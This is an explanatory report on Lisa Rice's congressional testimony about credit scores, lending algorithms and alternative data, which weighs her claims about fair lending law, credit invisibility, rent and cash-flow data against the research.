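# Lisa Rice's congressional testimony on AI, alternative data and fair lending

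## Rice's appearances before Congress and the lending law behind them

Lisa Rice is the president and chief executive of the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), a US civil rights organisation that fights discrimination in housing and lending. Between 2019 and 2024 she testified at at least eight congressional hearings, and at six of them she spoke about credit scores, lending algorithms or both. She argues that centuries of discrimination have shaped the data lenders use to build their models, so a model that makes no reference to race can still pass old disadvantages on to new applicants. She also thinks more representative data and compulsory testing for discrimination could fix this problem and allow the same technology to bring credit to people who now go without it.

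Rice spent 21 years at the Toledo Fair Housing Center in Ohio, rising to run it, before she joined the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Separate and Unequal* (2022), the record of a 2021 hearing. She still led NFHA in October 2026, when it issued *Statement from NFHA's President and CEO Lisa Rice* (2026). NFHA was founded in 1988 and is the national trade association for fair housing groups. *AI Innovation Explored*, Rice's 2024 statement to a House committee, gives its membership as over 170, while *Lisa Rice*, a short biography from the National Urban League, gives over 200.

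NFHA also brings lawsuits, so Rice testifies as both a campaigner and a litigant, and some of the evidence she cites comes from her own side's cases. NFHA reached early settlements with the insurers Prudential, State Farm, Nationwide and Allstate over automated scoring and pricing. In 2019 it settled with Facebook over advertising tools that let landlords and lenders exclude users by race. It also has its own AI research team, led by the data scientist Michael Akinwumi, and has published work jointly with FairPlay AI, which sells fairness testing to lenders.

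### The hearings, 2019 to 2024

| Date | Panel | Hearing | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2019 | House Financial Services Committee | Who's Keeping Score? | Credit bureaus and credit scores |
| 24 February 2021 | House Financial Services, Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee | How Invidious Discrimination Works and Hurts | Lending discrimination and its economic effects |
| 13 April 2021 | Senate Banking Committee | Separate and Unequal | The legacy of housing discrimination |
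| 7 May 2021 | House Financial Services, Task Force on Artificial Intelligence | Equitable Algorithms | Bias in housing and lending algorithms |
| 21 October 2021 | House Financial Services Committee | A Strong Foundation | Federal money for housing |
| 1 December 2022 | Senate Banking Committee | Fairness in Financial Services | Discrimination by banks |
| 31 January 2024 | Senate Banking, housing subcommittee | Artificial Intelligence and Housing | AI in renting, buying and lending |
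| 23 July 2024 | House Financial Services Committee | AI Innovation Explored | AI in finance and housing |

Rice does not appear to have testified since. NFHA instead sent its executive vice president, Nikitra Bailey, to two House hearings on housing supply in 2025. She addressed the housing subcommittee on 4 March (Bailey, 2025, *Building Our Future*) and the full Financial Services Committee on 3 December (Bailey, 2025, *Building Capacity*).

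Two other occasions are easy to confuse with these. Rice made much the same case to a Senate forum on "High Impact AI" in *Written Statement of Ms. Lisa Rice* (2023), dated 27 October 2023, but the forum was not a committee hearing. On 25 July 2019, a House task force held a hearing on alternative data, a subject on which people now cite Rice, but she was not a witness. The committee staff's briefing memo, *Examining the Use of Alternative Data in Underwriting and Credit Scoring* (House Financial Services Committee, 2019), lists five witnesses. Two of them testified alongside Rice at other hearings, Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center in February 2019 and Dave Girouard of the online lending company Upstart in May 2021.

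Rice began with credit files in 2019. Her statement was titled "Missing Credit", and the chief executives of all three national credit bureaus were also on the witness list, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Lisa Rice's Testimony Before the Full House Committee on Financial Services* (2019). Two years later, Rice (2021) opened *How Invidious Discrimination Works and Hurts* with a section on "Biased Technology" that covered areas from mortgage pricing to hiring, bail and hospital care. Her May 2021 testimony was entirely about algorithms. In December 2022 she mentioned algorithms only as an item in a list and spent most of her time on how banks treat Black customers and on a bill to close gaps in civil rights law, as the Senate Banking Committee's *Fairness in Financial Services* (2023) shows. Her July 2024 written statement covered tenant screening, insurance scoring, automated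 home valuation and chatbots as well as credit.

This widening is partly due to how NFHA defines AI, which it takes to be any computerised mechanism that finds patterns in data, makes predictions or other analyses from data or rules, or generates new patterns. A credit score easily meets that definition, so by this standard Rice was already talking about AI in 2019. She starts her history of AI in lending in the late 1950s, when Fair, Isaac and Company (now FICO) developed its first scoring system for credit applications, two years after the Dartmouth workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name.

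Rice defines AI broadly so that new rules do not overlook the older automated systems that still decide most applications. Senator Cynthia Lummis, the senior Republican at the January 2024 hearing, complained there that a rule proposed by the Securities and Exchange Commission was so broad that it covered basic spreadsheets, and she warned against using AI as an excuse to put new burdens on decades-old technology. She was not criticising Rice, and the hearing record, the Senate Banking Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Housing* (2026), shows her crediting Rice with first explaining to her how AI could reinforce bad behaviour. But her objection applies to any definition as broad as NFHA's.

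### How a credit score works, and what machine learning adds

Credit scores are based on files kept by the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Lenders tell the bureaus what each customer has borrowed and whether the customer paid on time, and the bureaus sell the resulting files. To build a score, a developer compares a large number of past files from people who repaid and people who did not, and identifies which entries were associated with later failure to repay. The developer turns those patterns into a formula that uses a new applicant's file to calculate a number, which ranks the applicant by estimated risk of not repaying.

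In a 2019 memo, the House Financial Services Committee's staff listed the factors in a credit score as payment history, credit utilisation (the share of available credit that a person is using), length of credit history and new accounts. Rice's list is similar but adds the number and type of accounts, collection actions and total debt. Neither list includes income or rent. Rice says utilisation makes up 30 per cent of the score.

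Lenders use credit scores for underwriting (deciding whether to lend) and pricing (mainly setting the interest rate). Mortgage lenders combine the score with other measures, such as the size of the loan relative to the home's value and the borrower's debts relative to income. A low score can therefore lead a lender to reject an applicant or charge more for the same loan.

The method doesn't work when a person's credit file is empty or nearly empty. People with no credit bureau record are called "credit invisible", and those whose record is too thin or too old to score are called "unscorable". The committee staff, relying on a 2015 estimate by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, put the first group at 26 million people and the second at 19 million. Rice argues that a major reason both groups exist is what she calls the dual credit market,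 in which mainstream banks serve white areas and payday and similar lenders serve other areas.

Girouard went further and attacked the score itself. In the House Financial Services Committee's *Equitable Algorithms* (2021), the record of the May 2021 hearing, he calls the FICO score, the banks' standard measure since its introduction in 1989, narrow and backward-looking. He cites an Upstart study of credit bureau records, which found that 45 per cent of Americans had access to credit on bank terms, yet 83 per cent had never defaulted on a loan. Upstart sells a rival method, so this comparison suited him. It also proves less than it seems to, because people whom the banks have always turned away, or who have only ever had a small loan, have had little opportunity to default. Their clean records are weak evidence of how they would manage a mortgage.

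In a conventional scoring formula, the developer picks a modest number of factors and largely fixes how they combine, often by adding points. With machine learning, the developer has software search a larger body of data for the combination that best predicts repayment. For example, a simple points formula might deduct the same amount from every applicant whose credit card is close to its limit. A machine-learning model could deduct a lot if the applicant has just applied for five other loans, and almost nothing if they have made steady payments for ten years.

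Vanessa Perry, a business professor at George Washington University who testified beside Rice in January 2024, treated this as a difference of degree. She told the senators that mortgage lenders had used complex formulas with many variables for years, and that AI models combine a wider range of data in more complex ways. Melissa Koide, the founder of the research group FinRegLab, had told the House task force in 2021 that some banks and other lenders were already using machine learning to assess applications for credit cards and for personal, car and small-business loans. They wanted to improve their predictions, make decisions faster and keep up with competitors.

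They give up some ability to see why the model reached its result. This is a legal problem as well as a technical one, because a lender has to explain why it refused an applicant or offered worse terms than the applicant expected.

Koide was cautious about whether machine learning makes lending fairer. She said the limited public research supported the claim that the models predict better, but their effect on inclusion seemed to depend on the data used. Some studies suggested gains when lenders applied machine learning to ordinary credit bureau data, while others found mixed or even negative effects when lenders added a supplementary source. The latter findings are awkward for Rice, who wants lenders to use new data and hopes AI will help them do it. Koide concluded that researchers needed to study the models both alone and together with the more promising kinds of financial data.

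### What the Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbid

Rice's legal argument relies on two statutes. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 forbids discrimination in housing, including mortgage lending, on grounds of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability and familial status, which broadly means having children in the household. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 covers all credit, to businesses as well as consumers. Its protected traits include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Rice loosely adds "source of income" to that list, but the Act protects people whose income comes from public assistance, not every source of income.

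Both laws cover mortgages, but only ECOA covers car loans. ECOA does not prohibit disability discrimination, so a borrower who suspects that a car lender rejected them because of a disability has to look to other laws for protection. Neither Act exempts software, and Rice told the House committee that a lender cannot escape liability by buying its model from someone else.

A person can prove discrimination in two main ways. The more familiar is disparate treatment, in which a lender treats people differently because of a protected trait. Lawyers often call this intentional discrimination, a misleading name because the applicant doesn't have to show prejudice or any wish to harm. The applicant can prove it with direct evidence, statistics, a comparison with similar applicants, or evidence that the lender's explanation is a pretext. A lending model that used race as a variable would be a clear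 example.

Disparate impact is about neutral rules. In Rice's account, which matches the one that the civil rights lawyer Stephen Hayes gave the House task force in 2021, the test has three steps:

1. A policy that is neutral on its face disproportionately harms members of a protected class.
2. The policy does not advance a legitimate interest.
3. If it does advance one, a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same interest.

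An applicant has to establish the first step and then either the second or the third. A disparity by itself is not unlawful.

Rice's example is a mortgage model that counts arrests. The rule is neutral because an arrest lowers anyone's chances by the same amount, but it disadvantages people of colour more because police in many places stop and arrest them more often. Her evidence for this is the Justice Department's investigation of the police in one city, Ferguson, Missouri. This unequal effect establishes the first step. Rice then assumes that arrests do not predict whether someone will repay a mortgage. If so, counting them does not help the lender, and the model fails at the second step.

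The example is simpler than most real cases, because most variables in a real credit model do predict something. If arrests slightly predicted default, the lender would have a legitimate interest in counting them, and the case would depend on the third step, whether the lender could build a model that worked as well without them. A less discriminatory alternative is a different model or rule that serves the lender's purpose with a smaller disparity. Hayes explained that for older kinds of model, lenders look for one by swapping variables in and out until they find a version that is as accurate but reduces the disparity. If no such version exists, the lender may keep using the model despite the disparity.

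NFHA says it found such an alternative in its case against Prudential. Its expert concluded that the company's scoring made Black customers pay more for home insurance than their risk could explain, and devised a method with a less unequal result. The case was settled. In a separate rental housing case, CoreLogic's screening program, CrimSAFE, played a part in stopping a woman from moving her disabled son into her flat because of an arrest that never led to a conviction. In 2023 a federal court held that CoreLogic was not liable for discrimination.

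Disparate impact also has weaker legal support in lending than when Rice described it in 2024. Under a rule in force since 21 July 2026, the CFPB no longer reads ECOA as covering it. It is unclear whether the courts will agree, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

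## How she says credit data and scoring models produce unequal results

Rice traces the disparities back to federal housing policy in the 1930s. She says that policy affects where people can borrow and what lenders record about them, and that developers train models on those records.

Her account mixes three claims that need different evidence. Scores are unequal if Black and Latino people have lower ones on average. They are inaccurate if they make people look riskier than they are. A lender discriminates unlawfully only if it breaks one of the statutes described above. Unequal scores can still be accurate, and a lender can break the law even when it relies on accurate scores. Rice easily shows that scores are unequal, but her evidence that they are inaccurate is patchier, and some of the research supports the opposite conclusion.

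### Redlining and the dual credit market

*Missing Credit* (Rice, 2019) traces the problem to the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a federal agency that began refinancing people at risk of foreclosure in 1933. Its maps showed the neighbourhoods it rated best in green and those it rated "hazardous" in red. The survey form had a space for the number of Black residents, and Rice reproduces the form for a Los Angeles district that was marked red although only 2 per cent of its people were Black. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures lenders against default, then made race a factor in its own lending rules. Between 1934 and 1962 the government backed more than $120 billion in mortgages, and fewer than 2 per cent of the loans went to people of colour.

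Rice probably overstates HOLC's role. In a 2021 working paper, *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s*, the economic historian Price Fishback and colleagues found that HOLC lent to Black homeowners and in the districts it marked red, and that its maps had little effect on where HOLC or the FHA made loans. The FHA, by contrast, largely excluded Black borrowers and inner-city neighbourhoods from the start. This shifts the blame from HOLC to the FHA, but both were federal agencies, so Rice's broader point still holds.

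Rice says that as banks pulled out of these areas, subprime lenders, cheque cashers and payday lenders moved in. To show that the split persists, she cites an analysis by the property website Trulia and NFHA. It found 35.1 per cent fewer traditional banking establishments in communities of colour than in majority-white areas, and twice as many alternative ones. She does not say whether the comparison allows for income, which also affects where banks open branches.

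Rice cites a 2012 CFPB study of credit scores for about 200,000 consumers. In postcodes where most people were not white, the median FICO score was at the 34th percentile, so the typical resident outscored only about a third of consumers. In majority-white postcodes, the median was at the 52nd percentile. These figures compare postcodes, which contain people of different races. The Federal Reserve compared individuals in a 2007 report to Congress on credit scoring and found a wider gap. On a rank-based scale of 0 to 100, white people averaged about 54, Hispanic people 38 and Black people 26.

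### What reaches the credit file

Suppose a woman with no other credit borrows $400 from a payday lender near her home. If she repays on time, the lender doesn't report it to the credit bureaus, so her file stays empty and the loan doesn't help her get a score. If she falls behind, the lender passes the debt to a collector, who reports it, and her file then has a single negative entry that can lower her score.

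Some lenders in this market do report good payments, but Rice says their customers' credit scores can still fall. In the House Committee on Financial Services hearing record, *Who's Keeping Score?* (2019), she says a borrower who never misses a payment can lose up to 20 points each time she uses such a lender, because the scoring formula counts that type of lender as a risk. She gives no source for the 20-point figure. Some drop is plausible, since FICO's standard explanations for a low score have included having too many accounts with consumer finance companies. A developer would include that factor because customers of those companies default more often on average. The factor could improve the formula's predictions overall and still be unfair to a careful borrower who has no bank nearby.

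James Peck, then head of the credit bureau TransUnion, partly supported her point. He told the Republican David Kustoff that the bureaus probably received more negative than positive data about bills such as phone and cable. The imbalance is the same as with payday loans, though he was not talking about those.

Rice proposes that the bureaus refuse bad reports from any lender that does not also send good ones. Several Republicans disliked the general idea of removing information from credit files. Roger Williams, who had been a car dealer for 50 years, said that "a deal is a deal" and worried that lenders would receive reports without any negative information. Thomas Brown, a lawyer whom the Republicans had invited, argued in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2019) that bad marks are valuable because people's past behaviour often predicts their future behaviour.

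He is right about that, and a missed payday loan payment surely predicts something, but it predicts less when the lender can't see the payments made on time. A lender who sees only the default can't tell whether the borrower missed one payment in fifty or the only one she ever owed.

### People the models cannot see

Borrowers who repay lenders that don't report are missing from the data that developers use to build models. In her May 2021 statement to the House Financial Services Committee, Rice said a model may therefore be unable to score these people, or may score them as riskier than they are because it was trained on data about people unlike them. Past refusals make this worse because lenders learn whether approved applicants repay but not whether rejected ones would have, so the data contains fewer examples from groups that lenders have often refused.

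Rice has said that about a third of Black and Latino people have no credit score, and that almost 40 per cent of Black adults in Detroit are credit invisible. Her national figure is a little high. In its 2015 report, *Data Point: Credit Invisibles*, the CFPB estimated that about 15 per cent of Black and Hispanic adults had no credit record, and that another 13 per cent of Black adults and 12 per cent of Hispanic adults had records that could not be scored. That left 28 per cent of Black adults and 27 per cent of Hispanic adults without a score, compared with 16 per cent of white adults.

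In 2025 the CFPB corrected its estimate of how many adults were credit invisible in 2010, cutting it from 26 million to 13.5 million. It put the 2020 number at about 7 million, or 2.7 per cent of adults. All of Rice's testimony came before this correction, as did the committee staff's use of the 26 million figure. Her Detroit figure now looks hard to believe unless it also includes people who have a record but no score. Having no record at all is much rarer than Congress was told, but the problem Rice describes remains because people without a score still can't get a loan that depends on one.

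### How discrimination can lower a score

Rice also argues that unfair treatment damages a person's credit file. In her example, one bank turns a woman down and a second quotes her a very high rate, so she applies to a third. Each application adds an enquiry to her file, which has no space to explain why she made so many.

When the Democrat Jennifer Wexton asked, Peck confirmed that a run of credit applications can lower a score, although checking one's own score does not. FICO tells consumers that one extra enquiry usually lowers a score by fewer than five points, and its newer formulas count all the mortgage enquiries or all the car-loan enquiries within 45 days as one. A borrower who applies to several banks for a mortgage within a month should therefore lose very little. Credit card applications are not grouped in this way.

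As evidence of this kind of treatment, Rice describes tests that NFHA ran at eight franchised car dealerships in Virginia in 2017. A white tester and a non-white tester asked about the same vehicle within 24 hours of each other, and the non-white tester always had the stronger finances. In 62.5 per cent of the tests, the dealer offered the non-white tester more expensive options. By the end of the loan, the worse offers would have cost those testers an extra $2,662.56 on average.

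The study was smaller than a figure like 62.5 per cent suggests. If NFHA ran one test at each dealership, that figure means five tests out of eight, and the average comes from five people. If the dealers had tossed a coin to decide which tester to overcharge, the non-white tester would have done worse in at least five of the eight tests about 36 per cent of the time. A coin toss is a lenient standard, because the dealers should have favoured the better-qualified non-white tester. Even so, eight visits in one state can't support Rice's statement that consumers are "highly likely" to meet discrimination when they shop for a car loan.

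Rice's argument about bad mortgages is stronger. Before the 2008 crash, some lenders sold expensive subprime loans to borrowers of colour who qualified for cheaper ones. Borrowers with costlier loans are more likely to default, and a default goes on their credit records as if it were entirely their own failure. The lender's unlawful act thus makes the record a misleading guide to how the borrower would handle a fair loan. According to Rice, the legal settlements that followed typically did not require anyone to correct the victims' credit records, and when they did, many of the victims could not be found.

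Rice overstated the number of borrowers steered into bad loans when she told the committee that the Justice Department had caught Bank of America pushing over 200,000 Black and Latino borrowers into predatory loans. The case concerned Countrywide, a lender Bank of America had bought, and ended in a $335 million settlement in 2011. The department alleged that Countrywide had charged more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers higher fees or rates than similar white borrowers, and had steered more than 10,000 into subprime loans.

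The bureau chiefs said little about any of this. When Alma Adams, a Democrat, asked what they did about discrimination in the data they receive, Peck asked her what she meant. She said she meant predatory and discriminatory loans, and all three replied that they monitor the companies that send them data and drop the bad ones. Craig Boundy of Experian had said earlier that his company cut off more than 100 in three years. But the checks he described were for accuracy, and a discriminatory loan can pass them all because the debt exists and the borrower did fall behind. Ayanna Pressley, another Democrat, asked Peck to name a company that TransUnion had dropped for predatory practices, and he could not do so on the spot.

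### The Berkeley study and the feedback loop

Finally, Rice argues that models trained on these records repeat the pattern and add to it. An applicant rejected by one model gets no chance to build the record she would need to be approved by the next. Low scores can also hurt people outside lending. Rice cites a case in which Bank of America's credit checks ruled out 11.5 per cent of Black job candidates and 6.6 per cent of white ones. Someone denied a job this way will find it harder to pay her bills.

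For lending itself, she relies on a University of California, Berkeley study by Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse and colleagues. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* uses the pricing rules of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages and take on the risk of default. In return, they charge the lender a fee from a grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. Two borrowers in the same square of the grid therefore present the lender with the same default cost, so if the Black borrower pays a higher interest rate than the white one, credit risk can't be the reason.

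The 2019 draft found that Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the gap on a $250,000 purchase loan is about $200 a year at first. The researchers estimated the total cost across the market at $765 million a year.

Rice has wrongly presented estimates for all lenders as if they covered only fintech lenders, meaning online lenders that price loans by algorithm. In 2019 she told Congress that borrowers of colour were paying an extra $250 million to $500 million a year "just in the FinTech space alone". In her 2021 statement to the House Financial Services Committee, she gave the $765 million figure straight after a sentence about fintech lenders, which leaves the same impression. Both figures come from drafts of the Berkeley study.

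In the 2019 draft, fintech lenders' price gap was about 40 per cent smaller than that of face-to-face lenders. Fintech lenders also showed no sign of discriminating in deciding whom to refuse, while face-to-face lenders did. The version that the *Journal of Financial Economics* published in 2022 lowered the total cost to "over $450 million" a year, again for all lenders. It found that the fintech gap was similar to other lenders' on Fannie and Freddie loans and smaller on FHA-insured loans.

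Other economists doubt that the rate gap shows discrimination. A borrower can pay "points", an upfront sum that buys a lower interest rate, and the Berkeley team's main data did not record them. Neil Bhutta and Aurel Hizmo used data that did in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), a study of FHA loans. They also found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid higher rates, but these borrowers had paid less in points, and the two differences cancelled out. Lenders had offered everyone the same choices of rates and points. Bhutta and Hizmo suggest that minority borrowers may have had less cash to spare, which would fit Rice's account of the wealth gap better than her account of biased algorithms. In a later study of loan refusals with Daniel Ringo, they found that risk factors explained most of the racial gap and left a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points, some of which probably reflected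 risks they could not observe.

To explain the rate gap, the Berkeley researchers suggested that lenders might charge more to people who shop around less. Rice adds that Black and Latino borrowers shop less because they have fewer banks nearby, so segregation leads to higher prices even through a model that doesn't use race. This may be true, though the study did not test it. Her argument is about weak competition, however, and the study can't show whether credit scores themselves are fair because it compared people with similar scores.

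### Whether scores misjudge risk

Some credit scores are wrong because of errors in credit reports. Chi Chi Wu, the consumer lawyer who testified beside Rice in 2019, cited a Federal Trade Commission study in which one consumer in five had a verified error in a credit report. One in twenty had errors serious enough to get them refused or charged more. Brown, who opposed much of what Rice wanted, thought such errors "almost certainly" did more harm to disadvantaged people, the young and immigrants, because their short credit histories give a scoring formula less data.

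Trey Hollingsworth, a Republican, argued that the market would ensure accuracy. He pointed out that investors valued Experian at $24 billion, while its assets on paper were worth about $2.2 billion. Most of the difference, he argued, was faith in its data, and lenders would leave if the data stopped predicting who repays. Mark Begor, the head of Equifax, agreed that lenders check this "intensely". The argument is good but limited, because lenders care most about whether scores work across all their customers, and a formula can predict well overall but less well for a minority of them. Wu added that lenders are the bureaus' customers, and that in disputes over errors the bureaus side with whoever supplied the data.

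In their 2021 paper *How Costly Is Noise?*, Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson compared credit scores with later defaults. They found that the scores were noisier for minority and low-income borrowers, meaning that people with the same score differed more in how likely they were to repay. The main cause was thin credit files. Building a separate model for each group would not have fixed the problem, because the files lacked the necessary information. They estimated that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by about half.

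This is probably the best support for Rice's claim about missing data. However, noise makes some people look too risky and others too safe, rather than lowering every score. It hurts the good borrowers whom a lender can't identify.

The Federal Reserve's 2007 report found that Black borrowers were more likely to fall behind on payments than white borrowers with the same score. *Credit Access in the United States*, a much larger 2025 study by Trevor Bakker and colleagues, found the same. If scores systematically exaggerated the risk of lending to Black people, Black borrowers would default less often than white borrowers with the same score.

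But Bakker and colleagues also made the reverse comparison and found that, among people who went on to repay equally well, Black borrowers had started with lower scores. Both results can be true because scores predict repayment imprecisely. When more people in a group default, the members who will repay tend to have credit files that look more like those of the members who won't. Someone concerned with the lender's risk will look at the first comparison and conclude that scores are lenient towards Black borrowers, while someone concerned with reliable applicants will look at the second and conclude that scores are harsh.

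The same study also fits poorly with Rice's claim that credit scores are largely "a function of wealth" and not of willingness or ability to pay. Bakker and colleagues found that income and the wealth they could observe explained only a small part of the gaps in repayment. Where people grew up mattered a good deal, which is closer to what Rice says about neighbourhoods.

Bill Foster, a Democrat who has programmed AI systems, suggested to Rice in 2019 that a model may be statistically correct when it rates some groups as riskier, because past discrimination left them with fewer wealthy relatives to borrow from when a payment is due. Rice replied that wealth was a huge part of the explanation but not all of it. Alexander Mooney, a Republican, worried that interfering could do harm. Brown agreed with him that removing whole categories of debt from scores would make credit more expensive or scarcer,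 and so could widen the wealth gap.

Neither side can settle this by showing that a model is accurate. The Fair Credit Reporting Act governs the credit bureaus but does not cover lenders' models, and Brown noted that "fair" in its title does not mean "equitable". Equitable treatment falls under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Foster gave the example of a lender who thinks a woman is a worse risk because she might become pregnant. He said the lender might have the statistics right, but the country has decided that lenders may not treat her differently for that reason.

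## Rent, cash-flow and other alternative data

If thin credit files make scores unreliable, giving lenders more data is an obvious remedy. Rice has asked for this since 2019, though her requests have changed. In her first statement, she complained that the credit bureaus "do not collect alternative or non-traditional credit information" that could help people get loans. In 2021 she also wanted developers to train models on records from lenders that serve poorer borrowers. By 2024 she was arguing that lenders should use rent and cash-flow data alongside credit scores and rely less on the scores themselves.

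These proposals fill different gaps in the training data. Rent and cash-flow records add facts about borrowers, while loans from community lenders add the kinds of borrower that banks seldom approve. The additional facts help only applicants who have such records, and adding borrowers helps only if they resemble future applicants.

Rice also wants the new data to reduce mortgage lenders' reliance on loan-to-value ratios, which compare the loan with the home's value, and debt-to-income ratios. She says that both, like credit scores, reflect wealth more than willingness or ability to pay. That is a fair criticism of loan-to-value ratios, which depend on how large a deposit the buyer can afford. It is much less convincing for debt-to-income ratios, since a person's income and existing debts directly affect whether they can afford another payment.

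### Rent payments

A tenant's five years of on-time $1,400 monthly rent payments are good evidence that she could manage a mortgage payment of the same size, but her credit file probably doesn't include them. Rice said in 2019 that under 1 per cent of files contained rent payments, although all three bureaus accepted them. The main obstacle was therefore that landlords didn't report them. She suggested that the bureaus work with technology firms on a cheap way for landlords to report, and that lawmakers strengthen tenants' protections at the same time.

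Her evidence is a 2018 analysis by Laurie Goodman and Jun Zhu of the Urban Institute, a Washington think tank, called *Rental Pay History Should Be Used to Assess the Creditworthiness of Mortgage Borrowers*. Despite the title, they studied mortgage payments. They sorted borrowers by whether they had missed a payment over two years, then tracked them for the next three. Those who had missed none rarely got into serious trouble. Since rent and mortgage payments are often similar in size, Goodman and Zhu argued that a clean rent record should be equally informative.

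That is plausible, but the study's data could not test it, because everyone in the study had already passed a mortgage lender's checks, which many of the tenants Rice has in mind could not pass. Rice also overstated the result in her 2021 statement to the House Financial Services Committee. She said that borrowers who missed no payment for two years paid on time for the next three, whereas the study found that they had a low rate of default.

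Fannie Mae has since put the idea into practice. In September 2021 its underwriting software began checking applicants' bank records, with their permission, for regular rent payments, which could count only in their favour. Fannie Mae had tested this on a sample of applicants who had not owned a home in the previous three years and whom the software had not approved, and found that 17 per cent could have been approved if their rent had counted. This is a large effect on approvals, but the test did not show how those applicants would have repaid their loans.

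Two newer credit scores, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, also use rent payments. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, approved both in October 2022. In July 2025 its director, William Pulte, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 for loans they sell to the two companies. Rice told Congress in 2024 that the new scores would be more inclusive because they include rent, utility and phone payments. But neither score can include a tenant's rent if the landlord doesn't report it.

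### The objection to fuller reporting

Chi Chi Wu's organisation, the National Consumer Law Center, has warned that more reporting can hurt the people it is supposed to help, and made that case about rent in *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022). A landlord who reports every payment also reports the late ones, so a tenant in difficulty may go from no credit record to a bad one. Other landlords check credit files, so one late payment could stop her from renting her next flat as well as from getting a loan. A tenant who lawfully withholds rent to force a repair could look like someone who can't pay.

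The Center makes a similar argument about gas and electricity. Some poor households fall behind in winter, when heating costs most and many states restrict disconnection, and catch up in spring. Monthly reporting would put several late payments on their credit files every year, even though they eventually pay what they owe.

This is a strong objection to reporting everything automatically, and Rice's 2019 proposals don't fully address it. Her proposed ban on reporting only negative information would not stop a landlord who reports every payment from damaging a struggling tenant's file. She called for tenant protections to curb fraud and abuse, but did not specify them.

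Fannie Mae counts rent only when it helps the applicant, which avoids most of the harm. This gives up some information, which matters if Thomas Brown is right that bad marks are often the most useful. Lenders might also start to treat a missing rent record as a bad sign. Still, applicants whose rent isn't counted today lose little if it remains uncounted.

In 2018 the House passed the Credit Access and Inclusion Act, which would have confirmed that landlords and utilities may report both on-time and late payments, but the bill did not become law. A 2026 House hearing, "Promoting Access to Credit for Everyday Americans", covered more bills on access to credit.

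### Cash-flow records

Bank records show wages coming in, bill payments going out and how close the balance comes to zero before payday. Melissa Koide of FinRegLab told the task force in May 2021 that prepaid card records can show much the same information. She said more people in poorly served communities have a bank account or prepaid card than a credit history.

Rice relies on FinRegLab's 2019 study, *The Use of Cash-Flow Data in Underwriting Credit*. The researchers took data from six companies that already used cash-flow data to lend to consumers or small businesses or to help people manage their money. They tested how well cash-flow measures predicted which customers would later run into trouble, and compared the results with traditional credit scores. On their own, the cash-flow measures generally did about as well as the scores. Using both often worked better, partly because cash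 flow helped distinguish borrowers with similar scores. Its predictive power also looked fairly consistent across racial groups, which suggests that it was not just a proxy for race.

Rice's summary, that cash-flow analysis can predict risk better than "traditional credit scores alone", fits the combined result, but the study doesn't support the stronger claim that bank records predict it better than credit scores do. The study also included no mortgages, and the companies could only supply results for people they had accepted.

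FinRegLab has since tested the combination of new data and machine learning that Koide wanted studied. *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) compared conventional and machine-learning models, with and without cash-flow data. Machine learning and cash-flow data each improved prediction, and the models with both did best. This is encouraging for Rice, although better prediction on past loans doesn't guarantee that a lender will use these models to approve more people.

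Using bank data also poses practical difficulties. Koide told the task force that the rules for letting consumers share it had not yet been written. The CFPB issued them in October 2024 and reopened them in 2025. Lenders also have to turn a pattern in hundreds of transactions into a reason that a rejected applicant can understand.

Privacy is probably the harder problem. Bank records can reveal a person's religion or disability through donations to a church or payments to a clinic. Rice wants people to be able to refuse to share their data without suffering for it. Lenders probably can't fully honour that. If good bank records get some applicants approved, applicants with the same credit file who keep their records private will do worse by comparison.

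### Community lenders and a shared pool

In 2021, Rice suggested two sources of data on additional borrowers. One was community development financial institutions, lenders whose mission is to serve people and places that banks neglect. The other was state housing finance agencies, which help people on modest incomes buy homes. Both have records of how these borrowers repay, so a developer could learn from those records without waiting for banks to change whom they approve.

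Rice did not cite a study of how well this works. These lenders often offer counselling, help with the deposit or cheaper loans. Their borrowers may repay well partly because of that support, so a model trained on their records could overestimate how well similar people would repay an ordinary bank.

Neither source shows whether the applicants a bank rejected would have repaid. Developers usually estimate this with reject inference. In one version, fuzzy augmentation, they build a model from approved borrowers and use it to estimate each declined applicant's chance of repaying. They then add that applicant to the data twice, once as repaying and once as defaulting, and weight each entry by its estimated probability. But these estimates come from the model the developers are trying to correct, so if it is wrong about people who rent or have thin credit files, the new data will repeat the mistake.

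Rice said such methods were hard to justify rigorously, and proposed lending to some of the declined applicants. Lenders would put these applicants into an experimental pool and share the credit risk by an agreed formula. The results would show how often the original refusals were wrong and give developers real repayment records for training their models.

Suppose lenders decline 4,000 loan applicants, then choose 200 of them at random and lend to them anyway. If 170 repay, that 85 per cent repayment rate suggests that about 3,400 of the declined applicants would have repaid. With a sample of 200, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the true number is probably between 3,200 and 3,600.

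Lenders would have to choose the 200 applicants at random, a point Rice did not mention. If they picked those who looked safest, the results would make the other 3,800 seem safer than they are. Even a random sample of 200 might include only 40 Black applicants. The margin of error for that group would then be around 11 points, too wide to show much about whether the model treats them fairly.

The result also does not mean that lenders should have approved all 4,000 applicants, because a 15 per cent default rate could easily eliminate the profit on loans at ordinary interest rates. The pool is valuable because lenders can learn from it which applicants repay, and use that to identify more of them with the next model.

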